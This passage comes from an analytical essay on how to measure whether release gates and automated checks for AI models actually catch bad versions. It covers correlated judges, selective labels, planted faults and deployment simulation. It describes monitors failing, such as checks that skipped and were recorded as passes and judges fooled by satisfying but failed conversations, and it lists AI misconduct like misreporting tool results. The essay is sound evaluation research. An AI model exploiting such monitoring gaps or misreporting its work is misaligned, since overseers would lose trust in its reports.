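If all 13 checks were useless and independent, and each had a 5% chance of looking useful, at least one would look useful by chance about 49% of the time. Xu therefore applied Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by 13, the next smallest by 12 and so on. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the check had nothing to do with the outcome. Engine-metadata's p-value rose from 0.0004 to 0.005, and it and script-error remained statistically significant. Version-pinning's rose from 0.035 to 0.39, so Xu doesn't count it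 as a finding. Xu also doesn't count manifest-DOM, which fired only on acceptable builds.

The estimates for the remaining nine checks were indistinguishable from zero. Three fired on nearly every build, three fired on a minority of both groups at similar rates, and three never fired. A larger sample might reveal a small difference for the second three, but a check that fires on every build cannot separate good releases from bad ones. None of the nine intervals extends above 0.061, which limits how useful any of these checks could be.

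A check with a low *J* can still be worth keeping. If it caught one rare fault, present in 1% of broken builds, and never fired on acceptable builds, its *J* would be only 0.01, but it might be the only protection against that fault. Two checks with a high *J* might also catch the same broken builds. Xu measured each check alone, so the results don't show what any check adds to the others.

Script-error also shows why the check with the highest *J* may not be the best choice for a gate. When Xu restricted the check to uncaught exceptions, it fired on 39 broken builds and 1 acceptable one, and *J* fell to 0.163. The full check caught 24 more broken builds but would have blocked 14 more acceptable ones. Which version is better depends on how harmful it is to release a broken build compared with blocking an acceptable one.

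Xu's labels are a weaker standard than independently observed outcomes, because they depend partly on the system's own judge. *J* may be too high for a check that reacts to the same visible features as the judge, and too low for one that finds faults the judge misses. Random errors in the labels would pull every *J* towards zero. For instance, if 10% of the builds under each label belonged under the other, a true *J* of 0.275 would appear as 0.22. Users also had less time to complain about builds from the end of the period. This was a convenience sample from a single deployment over a short window, so the proportion of useless checks may be quite different elsewhere.

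### Checks that did not run

The system skipped runtime checks on builds it judged unsafe to probe, and it recorded each skipped check as a pass. It skipped every runtime check except script-error on 40 of the 550 builds, and 39 of those 40 were broken. The same pattern appeared in all four runs that Xu examined. Across their 1,867 builds, the system skipped the runtime checks on 144 of 895 broken builds (16.1%) but only 1 of 972 acceptable ones (0.1%).

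These skips put a ceiling on how many broken builds a runtime check can catch. Let *s* be the share of broken builds that the check skips. Then

*recorded true-positive rate = (1 − s) × true-positive rate when the check runs*

The last term can't exceed 1, so the recorded rate can't exceed 1 − *s*, which is about 84% here. Even a check with perfect logic would catch only 751 of the 895 broken builds and record passes for the other 144. One run used four checks that were not in the main sample and had almost the same skip rate, which suggests that the surrounding software caused the skips. The runs may have included some of the same builds, so Xu doesn't treat the combined figures as a single statistical test.

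Xu recommends recording one of three values for each check: fired, ran without firing, or did not run. The third value would have been useful evidence in this system, since "did not run", treated as an alarm, has a *J* of 0.16 across the four runs, about the same as engine-metadata. However, in the main sample it flagged 39 broken builds and 1 acceptable one, the same counts as uncaught exceptions. If these are the same builds, a gate that already uses script-error would gain nothing from adding this alarm.

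Medical researchers have a similar convention for tests that give no clear answer. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* recommends reporting indeterminate results in a separate row and adding a conservative count that treats each one as an error. In Xu's main sample, the conservative count would add one false alarm for each runtime check that skipped builds, because a skip on a broken build already counts as a miss. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* also distinguishes missing results from uninterpretable ones. For a gate, a check that never started gives a missing result and one that crashed halfway gives an uninterpretable result, and engineers would repair the two differently.

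A check that finds a fault is useless if the gate doesn't use its result. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied their own company's agent for ordering food and drinks. In a batch of 100 test conversations, human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects, but the gate passed every conversation. In a set of 220 conversations, the AI judge attached a note about a suspected bug to 125. Its form had no category for faults in the order itself, so it filed 113 of the 114 notes on order confirmation and cart contents under "brand voice". The gate failed a conversation only when the agent crashed or didn't respond, or when a fixed assertion failed. It didn't use the judge's scores, so a more accurate judge would not have changed any of its decisions.

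### A detector that a new threshold would not repair

The two blank-frame checks are meant to catch builds that show users an empty or single-colour screen. Xu tested them on screenshots of 239 builds, of which human reviewers had labelled 90 blank and 149 acceptable. Their detector flagged none of the 239. Because it missed all 90 blank builds, its true detection rate is unlikely to be above 3.3%.

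The detector samples a sparse grid of points and fires only if they all have nearly the same colour. To see whether a more lenient setting would help, Xu tested the average brightness of the whole image, which the detector roughly approximates. Blank builds were darker, with a median of 37.1 against 57.3 for acceptable builds, but the two groups overlapped heavily. The best single cut-off would catch 84% of blank builds but also flag 66% of acceptable ones, or about 98 of the 149. Because average brightness barely distinguishes the two groups, moving the cut-off would only reduce one kind of error by increasing the other.

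Xu concludes that engineers need to change what the detector measures. The evidence for this is strong for average brightness but less direct for the colour grid, where a looser tolerance might do somewhat better. The reviewers' labels also have no stated protocol or measure of agreement. Still, the suite missed all 90 cases, so it had no working protection against a fault that users complain about, even though two of its checks were named after that fault.

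### Choosing the outcome to compare against

A company can also compare its gate with the wrong outcome. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) examined a common, inexpensive gate for customer-service agents. One AI model plays the customer, another scores the transcript, and the agent with the higher average score goes forward. Teams often validate such gates by checking that the scores agree with human satisfaction.

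The study ran 14 models from six providers at different settings, for a total of 25 agents and about 3,700 transcripts. The tasks came from tau2-bench, which Im also used, and a run counted as a success if it passed the benchmark's scorer. Three people who didn't know the results rated 150 transcripts from a related set for satisfaction.

Of the 40 conversations that the panel rated as satisfying, 23 (57.5%) had failed the customer's task, almost the same as the failure rate in the whole sample (57.3%). By these counts, the panel was satisfied with 23 of 86 failed conversations and 17 of 64 successful ones, or about 27% of each, so satisfaction had a *J* of roughly zero. Two AI judges still reproduced the panel's ratings closely, with rank correlations of about 0.85 and 0.83. A company's judge could therefore agree well with people without showing whether customers got what they asked for.

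One deliberately weakened agent, which had to stop after six steps, completed none of its tasks. The panel gave it an average satisfaction score of 4.64 out of 7, compared with 4.15 for the standard version, which completed 67%. These averages rest on few transcripts, but a company choosing between the two on satisfaction would have chosen the weakened agent.

The gate's own judge did better because it also saw the customer's goal and the agent's actions, and scored whether the agent had resolved the task. In the main set, 20.0% of the conversations it approved had failed, compared with 40.2% of all conversations. The published counts imply a *J* of about 0.33. Its ranking of the 25 agents closely matched their success rates (rank correlation 0.94).

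That correlation comes largely from pairs of agents that are far apart. When two agents' success rates differed by at least 10 percentage points, the gate ranked the worse one higher in 0.9% of pairs. That rose to 31% (27 of 87 pairs, with a 95% interval of 11.6% to 50.0%) when the rates were closer. For example, GPT-5.4 completed 77% of tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 81%, but the judge ranked them second and eighth. Release decisions usually compare a new version with a similar old one, so the error rate for close pairs matters more for a gate than the overall correlation.

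Some of these apparent errors may come from the benchmark. Each agent's success rate has a standard error of about 3 to 6 percentage points, enough to put close agents in the wrong order. Im found that the benchmark's scorer also makes errors. Averaging four judges didn't help, because they tended to make the same mistakes. When Bodhwani and colleagues let the gate decline to rank pairs whose scores were too close, its error rate on the rest fell to 14.8%, but it ranked fewer than half of the near-equal pairs. For the others, a company would need other evidence or have to treat the agents as tied.

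### Planting known faults

Release outcomes take time to observe, and some faults may never have occurred in a released version. An evaluator can instead break a working system on purpose and check whether the gate's result changes. The evaluator then knows which versions are bad without releasing them.

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) did this in *Layer-Isolated Evaluation* with the deterministic parts of their ordering agent, which don't call an AI model. Their baseline had 238 test cases in groups that each covered one part of the system, and the unmodified agent passed all of them. The researchers then disabled one part at a time.

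| Part disabled | Fall in overall pass rate (points) | Fall in that part's own tests (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection of out-of-scope requests | 1.7 | 36 |
| Detection of the customer's intent | 4.2 | 25 |
| Escalation | 4.6 | 50 |
| Defence scan | 5.0 | 63 |
| Rewriting of requests | 5.9 | 80 |
| Splitting of requests into sub-goals | 5.9 | 91 |

Disabling the rejection of out-of-scope requests made 4 of that part's 11 tests fail, but this barely changed the overall pass rate because there were 238 tests in total. A gate that required an overall pass rate of 95% would have approved the first three broken versions in the table. A seventh fault, in a component that many others depend on, lowered the overall rate by 26.5 points and would have been hard to miss.

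The chat-assistant gate has the same weakness. Only 10 of its 1,000 hard prompts might concern self-harm. If someone removed the self-harm filter, all 10 could fail, and a version with 8 other failures would still pass with 18 failures in total. A separate failure limit for each important category would catch this. Zhang and colleagues set limits by group and recorded groups with no tests as null, so that an untested group couldn't appear to have a perfect score.

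The result partly follows from the experiment's design, because the researchers wrote each group of tests for the part they later disabled. They also chose all seven faults themselves. Software engineers have studied for years whether tests that catch planted faults also catch the faults that arise in practice. They use mutation testing, which makes small automatic changes to a program and counts how many the tests detect.

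The evidence on whether planted faults are a good substitute for real ones is mixed. In *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?*, Just found that a test suite's ability to detect planted faults correlated with its ability to detect 357 real ones. In *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021), Petrović, Ivanković and Fraser analysed almost 15 million planted faults at Google and concluded that they were coupled with past high-priority bugs, so that a test written for the planted fault could have prevented the real one. But *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) cites research by Papadakis and colleagues in which the correlation was weak once they accounted for the number of tests. *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?* (2023) compared 32,002 planted faults with 144 real ones and found that only about 10% of the planted faults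 were strongly coupled to a real one, and about half of the real faults had a strongly coupled planted fault. *Is mutation an appropriate tool for testing experiments?* found that faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones.

Bodhwani and colleagues found a particularly large difference between a check's performance on planted failures and on natural ones. They tested a free signal that records only whether a conversation ran to its end. When they weakened agents by cutting their output or number of steps, this signal tracked success slightly better than the paid AI judge. But it caught only 3.5% of the 1,485 natural failures in the main set, because the other conversations ended normally with the task undone. A company that had tested only with planted faults might have replaced the judge with a signal that missed nearly all natural failures.

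Two recent benchmarks have rules for reducing such errors. *CatchBench* (2026) requires each planted fault to match a documented way in which agents fail, and to leave no trace that reveals it to a detector. These rules are hard to satisfy, since both of the benchmark's own kinds of fault failed one of its five requirements on a set of 188 agent runs. *SSCBench* (2026) plants a fault only after the agent has solved the same task without it. It separately reports runs in which the agent never used the affected information or the result was undecidable. Counting a fault that never took effect as a miss would make a check look worse than it is.

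Before its first release, a company can plant faults to test whether a check can react to them. It needs observed outcomes to learn whether it planted the right faults and whether the check's alarms track the failures that users actually meet.

### The missing outcomes of blocked candidates

A gate also affects which outcomes the company can observe. Suppose the chat-assistant gate has checked 30 candidates and blocked 10. Of the 20 released, 4 exceeded the limit in use. The company knows it had 4 false clearances but not how many of the 10 blocks were false, and it needs both numbers to calculate *J*.

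| Assumption about the 10 blocked candidates | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| All would have exceeded the limit | 10 of 14 (71%) | 0 of 16 (0%) | 0.71 |
| Half would have exceeded it | 5 of 9 (56%) | 5 of 21 (24%) | 0.32 |
| All would have met it | 0 of 4 (0%) | 10 of 26 (38%) | −0.38 |

The same records could come from a good gate or from one that does worse than chance. Waiting for more releases won't settle which it is, because the gate will keep blocking candidates and nobody will see how those would have turned out.

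Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes it in bail decisions, where a judge who detains a defendant never learns what that person would have done if released. Lenders likewise never learn whether the applicants they refuse would have repaid. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) explains that testing a credit model only on accepted borrowers overstates its performance, because the lender already considered those borrowers the least risky.

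Xu's labels avoid the gap only by counting every build that the judge rejected as broken. If the judge rejected a build that users would have liked, the data still count the rejection as correct. People can't always reconstruct the reason for a rejection later, because 32.5% of the judge's rejections across a much larger set of builds from the same system had no recorded issue.

The company can still answer some questions using the released versions. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls working on a model for approving small loans. He could use repayment records to check the model where it rejected applicants whom loan officers had approved, but not where it approved applicants they had refused, because those applicants never received loans. Likewise, the chat-assistant company can test a stricter threshold of 1% by checking the outcomes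 of released versions that scored between 1% and 2%. It can't test a looser threshold of 4% that way, because it has never released a version that scored between 2% and 4%.

### Recovering some of the missing outcomes

A shadow run gives a candidate real inputs but hides its outputs from anyone who could act on them. Hospitals call this a silent trial. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of a model that reads ultrasound images of infants' kidneys and predicts which will need surgery. On held-out data from the original collection, the model flagged 92% of the kidneys that needed surgery and 31% of the others, for a *J* of 0.61. In the silent trial, which covered 523 kidneys and did not affect any patient's treatment, it flagged every kidney, so its *J* was 0. The main cause was a difference in image format. After the researchers changed how they prepared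 the images and retrained the model, its *J* in a second silent trial was about 0.5.

The hospital could score the hidden predictions because it later learned which infants had surgery. A hidden reply from a chat assistant has no comparable result, because the user never reads it and their next message responds to the released version's reply. The company can grade the hidden replies to estimate how often a blocked candidate would misbehave, but it can't observe complaints or harm. *AI as an intervention* describes silent trials as measuring an outcome that correlates with the one of interest. The methods used in silent trials also vary, and *Clinical AI Beyond Development* reports that there is no formal guidance for them in healthcare.

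A limited trial goes further by releasing a blocked candidate to a small group. Suppose 5,000 volunteers each send version B ten messages a day for a week, or 350,000 messages. At version B's true rate of 6 unacceptable replies per 100,000, the company should see about 21, from which it would estimate a rate between about 3.7 and 9.2 per 100,000. This would be good evidence that the gate had blocked an acceptable version, at least for people like the volunteers. To learn about the gate in general, the company should choose at random which blocked candidates to try, because staff might otherwise pick the ones they already expect to do well.

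Lenders can do the equivalent by approving some loans at random. Kozodoi and colleagues used a sample of such loans to test a statistical method that estimates a credit model's performance on all applicants. They found that using the method to set acceptance rates could raise profits by about 8%, while trying to infer what individual rejected applicants would have done helped much less. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) points out that random approval is expensive because the lender must lend to high-risk people it would normally refuse. A trial of a blocked AI model is risky for a similar reason, and it may harm volunteers and other people as well as the company. Such a trial is suitable only when the likely failures are minor and the company can stop it quickly.

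The least risky option is to run a new gate on older versions whose outcomes the company already knows. This requires keeping those versions working, with their original instructions and filters. The results can also make the gate look more accurate than it is. If staff collected the hard prompts from conversations in which older versions misbehaved, as OpenAI did, those versions will fail partly because of how staff chose the prompts. The older versions also had to pass whatever gate existed at the time, so the worst candidates are missing from the comparison. There are usually few older versions to test, too. If the new gate stops all 4 of the company's known bad releases, its true-positive rate could still be as low as about 40%.

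## How much a pass from a set of tests is worth

How far an organisation can trust a pass depends on how often its gate makes each kind of error and on which candidates it puts through the gate. The precision of a pass is the probability that a passing candidate is acceptable. It depends on the share of acceptable candidates that the gate passes (*σ*), the share of unacceptable candidates that it passes (*q*), and the number of unacceptable candidates in the pool for every acceptable one (*Ω*).

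For each good candidate in the pool, the gate passes on average *σ* good candidates and *Ω × q* bad ones. Precision is the good share of those passes:

*precision = σ / (σ + Ω × q)*

In these terms, separation *J* is *σ − q*, which leaves out *Ω*.

### When good candidates are rare

Suppose a gate passes 95% of good candidates and 5% of bad ones. Its *J* is 0.90, about four times that of the best check in Xu's suite. The table shows this gate's results for 1,000 candidates as the share of good ones falls.

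| Good candidates in 1,000 | Good passes | Bad passes | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 475 | 25 | 95% |
| 100 | 95 | 45 | 68% |
| 20 | 19 | 49 | 28% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 49.5 | 16% |

In every row, the gate passes 95% of good candidates and 5% of bad ones. In the last two rows, bad candidates outnumber good ones by so much that most passes are false clearances.

A second gate that passes 90.1% of good candidates and 0.1% of bad ones also has a *J* of 0.90. If 20 of 1,000 candidates are good, its precision is 95%, compared with 28% for the first gate. So when good candidates are rare, the ratio of *q* to *σ* is a better guide to precision than the difference between them.

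The same arithmetic applies to A/B tests, in which software companies show two versions of a product to randomly chosen users. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) uses companies' published success rates to calculate what share of apparent improvements would be false. It assumes that a test detects 80% of real improvements and wrongly reports one for 2.5% of changes that do nothing. At Microsoft's success rate of 33%, 5.9% of apparent improvements would be false. At 10%, the rate for Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix, 22% would be. If the tests detected only 20% of real improvements, the 22% would rise to 53%. Rejecting more good candidates therefore also makes a pass less trustworthy, unless the gate rejects more bad ones as well.

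A company can sometimes infer the share of good candidates, *g*, from the gate's overall pass rate:

*g = (pass rate − q) / (σ − q)*

Kohavi gives an equivalent formula in a comment on the paper. If the first gate above passed 23% of candidates, about 20% of all candidates were good (0.18 divided by 0.90). The estimate needs many candidates, because the pass rate over a dozen could easily be off by 10 percentage points.

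A clean result on a small test also barely changes the odds when failures are rare. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compares a model that responds harmfully to 1 prompt in 1,000 with one that does so for 1 in 2,000. The first model is 0.77 times as likely as the second to get through 520 prompts without a harmful reply. Someone who initially thought the tested model was equally likely to be either one would lower the probability that it is the worse model only from 50% to about 44%.

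### Requiring more passes

The obvious remedy is to add tests. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (Pollanen, 2026) calculates the effect for a gate that requires at least *r* passes out of *k* tests. In the main configuration, a bad candidate passes any one test 30% of the time, a good candidate fails any one test 5% of the time, and there are 100 bad candidates for every good one. With a single test, precision (the share of passing candidates that are good) is only about 3%.

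If the tests err independently, their probabilities multiply. A bad candidate passes all eight tests with probability 0.3⁸, or about 0.007%, and a good one with probability 0.95⁸, or 66%. That gives a precision of 99.0%. Seven tests would give only 97.0%, so reaching 99% takes eight tests.

A gate with more independent tests can allow some failures. With 20 tests, requiring a candidate to pass all of them would keep only 36% of good candidates, while requiring 15 passes keeps nearly all of them, with a precision of 99.6%. Pollanen recommends the most lenient rule that meets the target, because each extra required pass rejects some good candidates. Anything mandatory, such as a working self-harm filter, still needs a separate check that every candidate must pass.

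### Why tests miss the same flaws

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if a flaw that escapes one test is no more likely than any other to escape the next. Suppose half of the bad candidates have obvious flaws, which each test misses 10% of the time, and half have well-hidden flaws, which each test misses 50% of the time. The average miss rate is still 30%, but about 0.2% of bad candidates pass all eight tests, roughly 30 times the share that multiplying the average rate gives. Nearly all of these have well-hidden flaws, and a ninth test of the same kind would miss half of them.

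Pollanen's model replaces the two groups with a continuous range. Each candidate has a hidden value *θ*, drawn from a normal distribution. For a bad candidate, *θ* represents how well its flaw escapes the whole suite; for a good one, how clearly the suite registers its competence. The candidate's score on each test is

*S = √ρ × θ + √(1 − ρ) × ε*

where *ε* is random noise, drawn afresh for each test. The candidate passes if *S* exceeds a cut-off, which Pollanen sets separately for good and bad candidates to keep the two error rates at 5% and 30%. The correlation *ρ* is 0 when the tests err independently and approaches 1 when they all repeat the same verdict. Once *θ* is fixed, the tests are independent, so Pollanen calculates the probability of at least *r* passes for each value of *θ* and averages the results.

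Separate development does not guarantee independent errors. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had students at two universities write 27 programs from one specification, then ran every program on a million inputs. On 1,255 inputs, more than one program failed. Their statistics imply that independent failures would have produced about 126 such inputs. The students worked alone but found the same parts of the problem hard. Four of them, for example, assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, an assumption that fails at limited precision.

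Language models that grade other models' replies also share errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another, and a majority vote did not meaningfully outperform the best single judge. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found higher correlations among more accurate models and among models from the same developer, so upgrading every judge to the best available model could make their errors more alike. Training a second judge from the same base model doesn't help much either. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), two such judges, trained with different random seeds, had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. If 12 tests all use one judge, they may therefore all miss the same failures.

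### What correlation costs

The next table gives Pollanen's results for a gate that requires a pass on every test, with the same error rates and pool as before.

| Correlation *ρ* | Tests for 90% precision | Good candidates kept | Tests for 99% precision | Good candidates kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 73.5% | 8 | 66.3% |
| 0.1 | 9 | 65.7% | 13 | 55.9% |
| 0.2 | 13 | 60.2% | 26 | 43.1% |
| 0.3 | 25 | 50.8% | 74 | 29.6% |
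| 0.4 | 63 | 41.3% | 377 | 17.9% |
| 0.5 | 272 | 31.5% | 5,182 | 9.7% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the company would need 5,182 tests and would reject more than nine in ten good candidates. The first few tests stop the bad candidates whose flaws are easy to find. Each later test stops few of the remaining bad candidates but still rejects good candidates that the suite measures poorly. Pollanen proves that as such a suite grows, precision approaches 100% and the share of good candidates kept approaches zero.

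Correlation also removes the option of a lenient rule. At a correlation of 0.3, no rule for 20 or 40 tests reaches 99% precision. With 80 tests, the only rule that reaches it requires a pass on all 80, and that rule rejects 72% of the good candidates.

### Five hundred checkpoints

Pollanen considers a team with 500 checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training. About 2% of them, or 10, are good. The team has 12 tests with the same error rates as before, and it assumes a correlation of 0.2 without measuring it.

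| Passes required | Precision if *ρ* = 0.2 | Expected false releases | Precision if *ρ* = 0.4 | Expected false releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 12 | 0.569 | 7.2 | 0.265 | 25.7 |
| 11 of 12 | 0.792 | 2.3 | 0.402 | 12.8 |
| 12 of 12 | 0.937 | 0.4 | 0.616 | 4.3 |

Even if the correlation is 0.2, as the team assumes, no rule reaches 99% precision. The strictest rule has a precision of 0.937 and should clear about six good checkpoints and 0.4 bad ones. If the correlation is 0.4, the same rule clears about seven good checkpoints and 4.3 bad ones, and its precision is 0.616. Assuming 0.2 when the correlation is 0.4 therefore overstates the rule's precision by 0.32, about twice the 0.15 lost by requiring 11 passes instead of 12. A plan to enlarge the suite based on the wrong correlation would also fall far short, since 99% precision would take 22 tests at 0.2 but 216 at 0.4.

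These figures apply to a checkpoint drawn at random before testing. If the team uses another rule to pick one checkpoint from those that passed, that checkpoint's chance of being good may be higher or lower.

The team can't estimate *ρ* from a public leaderboard, because *ρ* is the correlation between tests among candidates that are all good or all bad. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found an average rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks across a large population of models, but much of that could arise because better models do better on everything. Even if two tests with Pollanen's error rates err independently, their pass-or-fail results will have a correlation of about 0.45 on a pool that is half good and half bad. To estimate *ρ*, the team has to know which candidates are good and compare the tests separately on the good and bad candidates.

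When nobody has those data, the medical paper *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* recommends trying low, moderate and high correlations between the tests' errors. It gives the example of a screening test that detected 9 of 10 colorectal cancers and is repeated, with a positive result in either round counting as positive. If the errors were independent, the two rounds together would detect 99% of cancers. If the second round missed exactly the same cancers as the first, they would still detect only 90%. A release team can also try all three levels of correlation to see whether its decision would change, as it does for Pollanen's team.

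### Certifying a gate from labelled data

Pollanen also gives a way to guarantee a minimum precision for a gate without assuming anything about *ρ* or normal distributions. The team runs the gate on candidates it already knows to be good or bad, then uses exact binomial bounds to calculate an upper limit for *q* and a lower limit for *σ*. If none of *N* bad candidates passes, for example, the upper limit for *q* is the highest pass rate at which *N* failures in a row would still be plausible. Putting both limits into the precision formula gives the guaranteed minimum.

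The team may choose among several gates if it fixes the shortlist, the tests and the thresholds before it looks at these data. With 20 gates there are 40 limits, so dividing an overall error allowance of 5% equally gives each limit 0.125%. The team can then pick the most lenient gate that meets the target, and the guarantee still holds.

Showing that a gate meets a strict target can take a very large number of bad candidates. Suppose there are 100 bad candidates for every good one, the target is for 99% of passing candidates to be good, and the gate has been shown to pass at least 30% of the good ones. Then *q*, the share of bad candidates that pass, must be below about 0.003%. To establish that for one of 20 gates, the team needs to test about 221,000 bad candidates and have none pass. If the gate passes only 9.7% of good candidates, the team needs about 682,000.

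A lower precision target in a pool with more acceptable candidates requires far less testing, but may still be unachievable. Suppose the chat-assistant company fixes one gate and runs it on its 40 earlier versions. The gate stops all 20 bad versions and passes 17 of the 20 acceptable ones. With 95% confidence, the gate's pass rate is at most 16.8% for bad versions (*q*) and at least 62.1% for acceptable ones (*σ*). These bounds guarantee a precision of 79% if half of future candidates are acceptable, but only 29% if a tenth are.

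### A developer with a few releases a year

Raising that 79% to 90% would take 52 bad versions instead of 20, with none passing. A developer that assesses six candidates a year, half of them bad, would need more than 17 years to collect 52. By then it would have replaced the models, the tests and probably the product. The guarantee also requires the versions to be independent observations, and successive versions aren't, because they share training data and methods. Such a developer shouldn't claim a precision such as 99% for its gate, because it can't show that the figure is true.

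A developer that spends months on each candidate probably produces a higher share of good ones than the team with 500 checkpoints. If 80% are good, a gate that passes 95% of good candidates and 5% of bad ones has a precision of 98.7%. But 80% of candidates would be good even if the developer released them all without testing, so much of the confidence comes from how it builds its models. The developer has to justify the 80% separately, because the gate's results on a few candidates can't establish it.

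Repeated attempts reduce this advantage. If staff make only superficial changes after each failure and resubmit, a gate that passes 5% of bad candidates could pass essentially the same bad version within five attempts about 23% of the time, assuming independent errors. Recording failed attempts would at least show how many tries a passing candidate had.

Before adding tests, the developer can also plant faults and check whether different tests miss the same ones. Two tests that each miss 15 of 50 planted faults would share about 4 or 5 misses if their errors were independent. Twelve shared misses would suggest that the second test mostly duplicates the first. Planted faults may not resemble natural ones, so a low count is weaker evidence of independence than a high count is of duplication.

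### When every test asks the wrong question

Pollanen's paper presents its results as calculations for chosen values, not measurements of real gates. The model gives every test the same error rates and links all the tests through one hidden factor, though a real suite may have several groups of related tests. It also assumes that every test is a noisy indicator of the same outcome. The proof that enough tests can reach any precision below 100% depends on being able to keep adding such tests.

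Tests with similar names may not meet this condition. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Benchmarks labelled as testing bias, refusal of harmful requests or detection of unsafe content often had correlations near or below zero with others under the same label. Whether two benchmarks used a language model as judge predicted their similarity better than whether they were meant to measure the same thing. The accuracy score on BBQ, a widely reported test of social bias, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues don't take weak correlations as proof of bad design, since safety may consist of several distinct properties. But a low correlation isn't enough to show that two tests are useful together in a gate, because they may disagree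 either because they make different errors about the release outcome or because one of them is unrelated to it.

A test of the second kind passes good and bad candidates at the same rate. If ten independent tests each passed 95% of both, about 60% of each group would pass all ten. Precision would be the same as before testing, and the company would have rejected about 40% of its good candidates.

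More often, a suite detects some kinds of bad candidate but cannot detect another. Suppose 25 of the 490 bad checkpoints misbehave only in long conversations, and all 12 tests use single messages. Those 25 pass as often as the good ones. Under the strictest rule, with the correlation at the assumed 0.2, the team would clear about 6 good checkpoints and 16 bad ones, for a precision of 28% instead of 93.7%. Adding 1,200 single-message tests could not raise precision above 29% (10 of 35), because such tests cannot separate the 25 bad checkpoints from the 10 good ones.

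A single test of long conversations would help this team more than any number of additional single-message tests. Scannell and Bosley reached a similar result for drug discovery in *When Quality Beats Quantity* (2016). Drug researchers screen huge numbers of compounds to find the few that will work in patients. In their model, raising the correlation between a screening test and the clinical outcome by 0.1 could be worth as much as screening 10 or even 100 times as many compounds.

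## Forecasting behaviour in use and checking the forecast after release

A test that resembles real use would help the chat-assistant company more than another thousand hard prompts. The company could also state the result as a prediction, for example that users will get 6 unacceptable replies per 100,000 in the first 30 days. The gate would compare that forecast with the limit of 10, and a month later the company could use its logs to measure the forecast's error. A 2% pass mark on hard prompts can't be checked this way, because it doesn't predict the rate users will see.

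Staff can also use the errors in past forecasts to decide how much margin to allow. If earlier forecasts were often too low by a factor of two, a forecast of 6 is too close to a limit of 10, because the actual figure could be 12. If a worrying forecast leads staff to add a filter, they have to forecast again, because the old forecast was for the system without the filter.

### How deployment simulation works

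OpenAI calls its method deployment simulation. It replays past conversations with a new model, in steps that Williams and colleagues set out:

1. Staff draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message, which is called the prefix, and delete what came after.
2. The candidate writes the next reply to each prefix, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
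3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Staff add any important new kinds to their list and then freeze the graders, so that nobody can later change what counts.
5. The share of replies that each grader flags becomes the forecast for that category.
6. After release, staff run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

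Because the prefixes are a random sample of real use, hard and ordinary requests appear in their usual proportions. The company no longer has to estimate the share of hard requests and the failure rate for each kind separately, but it must assume that next month's users will make roughly the same kinds of requests as last month's.

Simulating deployment also needs a large sample. At a true rate of 10 per 100,000, a simulation of 100,000 replies should contain about 10 failures, but chance alone could easily make it 5 or 16. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the method's lower limit at about 1 in 200,000 messages, so rarer harms need other evidence.

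The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Eleven of the 20 categories cover disallowed content, such as hate. The other nine mostly cover dishonest or unhelpful conduct, such as inventing facts or misreporting what a tool returned. The team fixed its GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the outcomes. Its forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are weaker evidence because it made them in retrospect.

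### Predicting which way a rate will move

Nine categories also had scores on OpenAI's hard prompts, which gave 27 comparisons across three changes of model. In 13 of these, the rate in use changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of the 13, and the hard prompts did so in 7.

Part of that gap comes from extremism, where every model scored 0.0% on the hard prompts, so those prompts missed all three changes. Without that category, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the hard prompts in 7 of 10. The simulation's only miss, which the hard prompts shared, was the rise in sexual content between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The simulation had forecast a fall from 56.2 to 37.8 per 100,000.

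For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the hard prompts 9 times, little better than chance. A release team can't know in advance which changes will be large, only how large the simulation forecasts them to be. By the published figures, the simulation forecast a change of at least 1.5-fold in 12 cases and got the direction right in 10. That is a lower rate than 12 of 13, but it shows how far a team could have relied on the simulation before release.

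### Predicting the rate itself

OpenAI reports that the forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5, so the forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 might be 15 or 6.7. Across 60 pairs of category and release, forecasts and outcomes correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

The correlation overstates how good the forecast is, because some categories are a hundred times as common as others in every model. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 between forecast and outcome, while using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast gives about 0.87.

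Williams and colleagues had anticipated that comparison. They registered in advance the hypothesis that their forecasts would beat a baseline that assumes nothing will change. If a grader flags *K* of *N* real replies and the forecast rate was *p*, the forecast's score is

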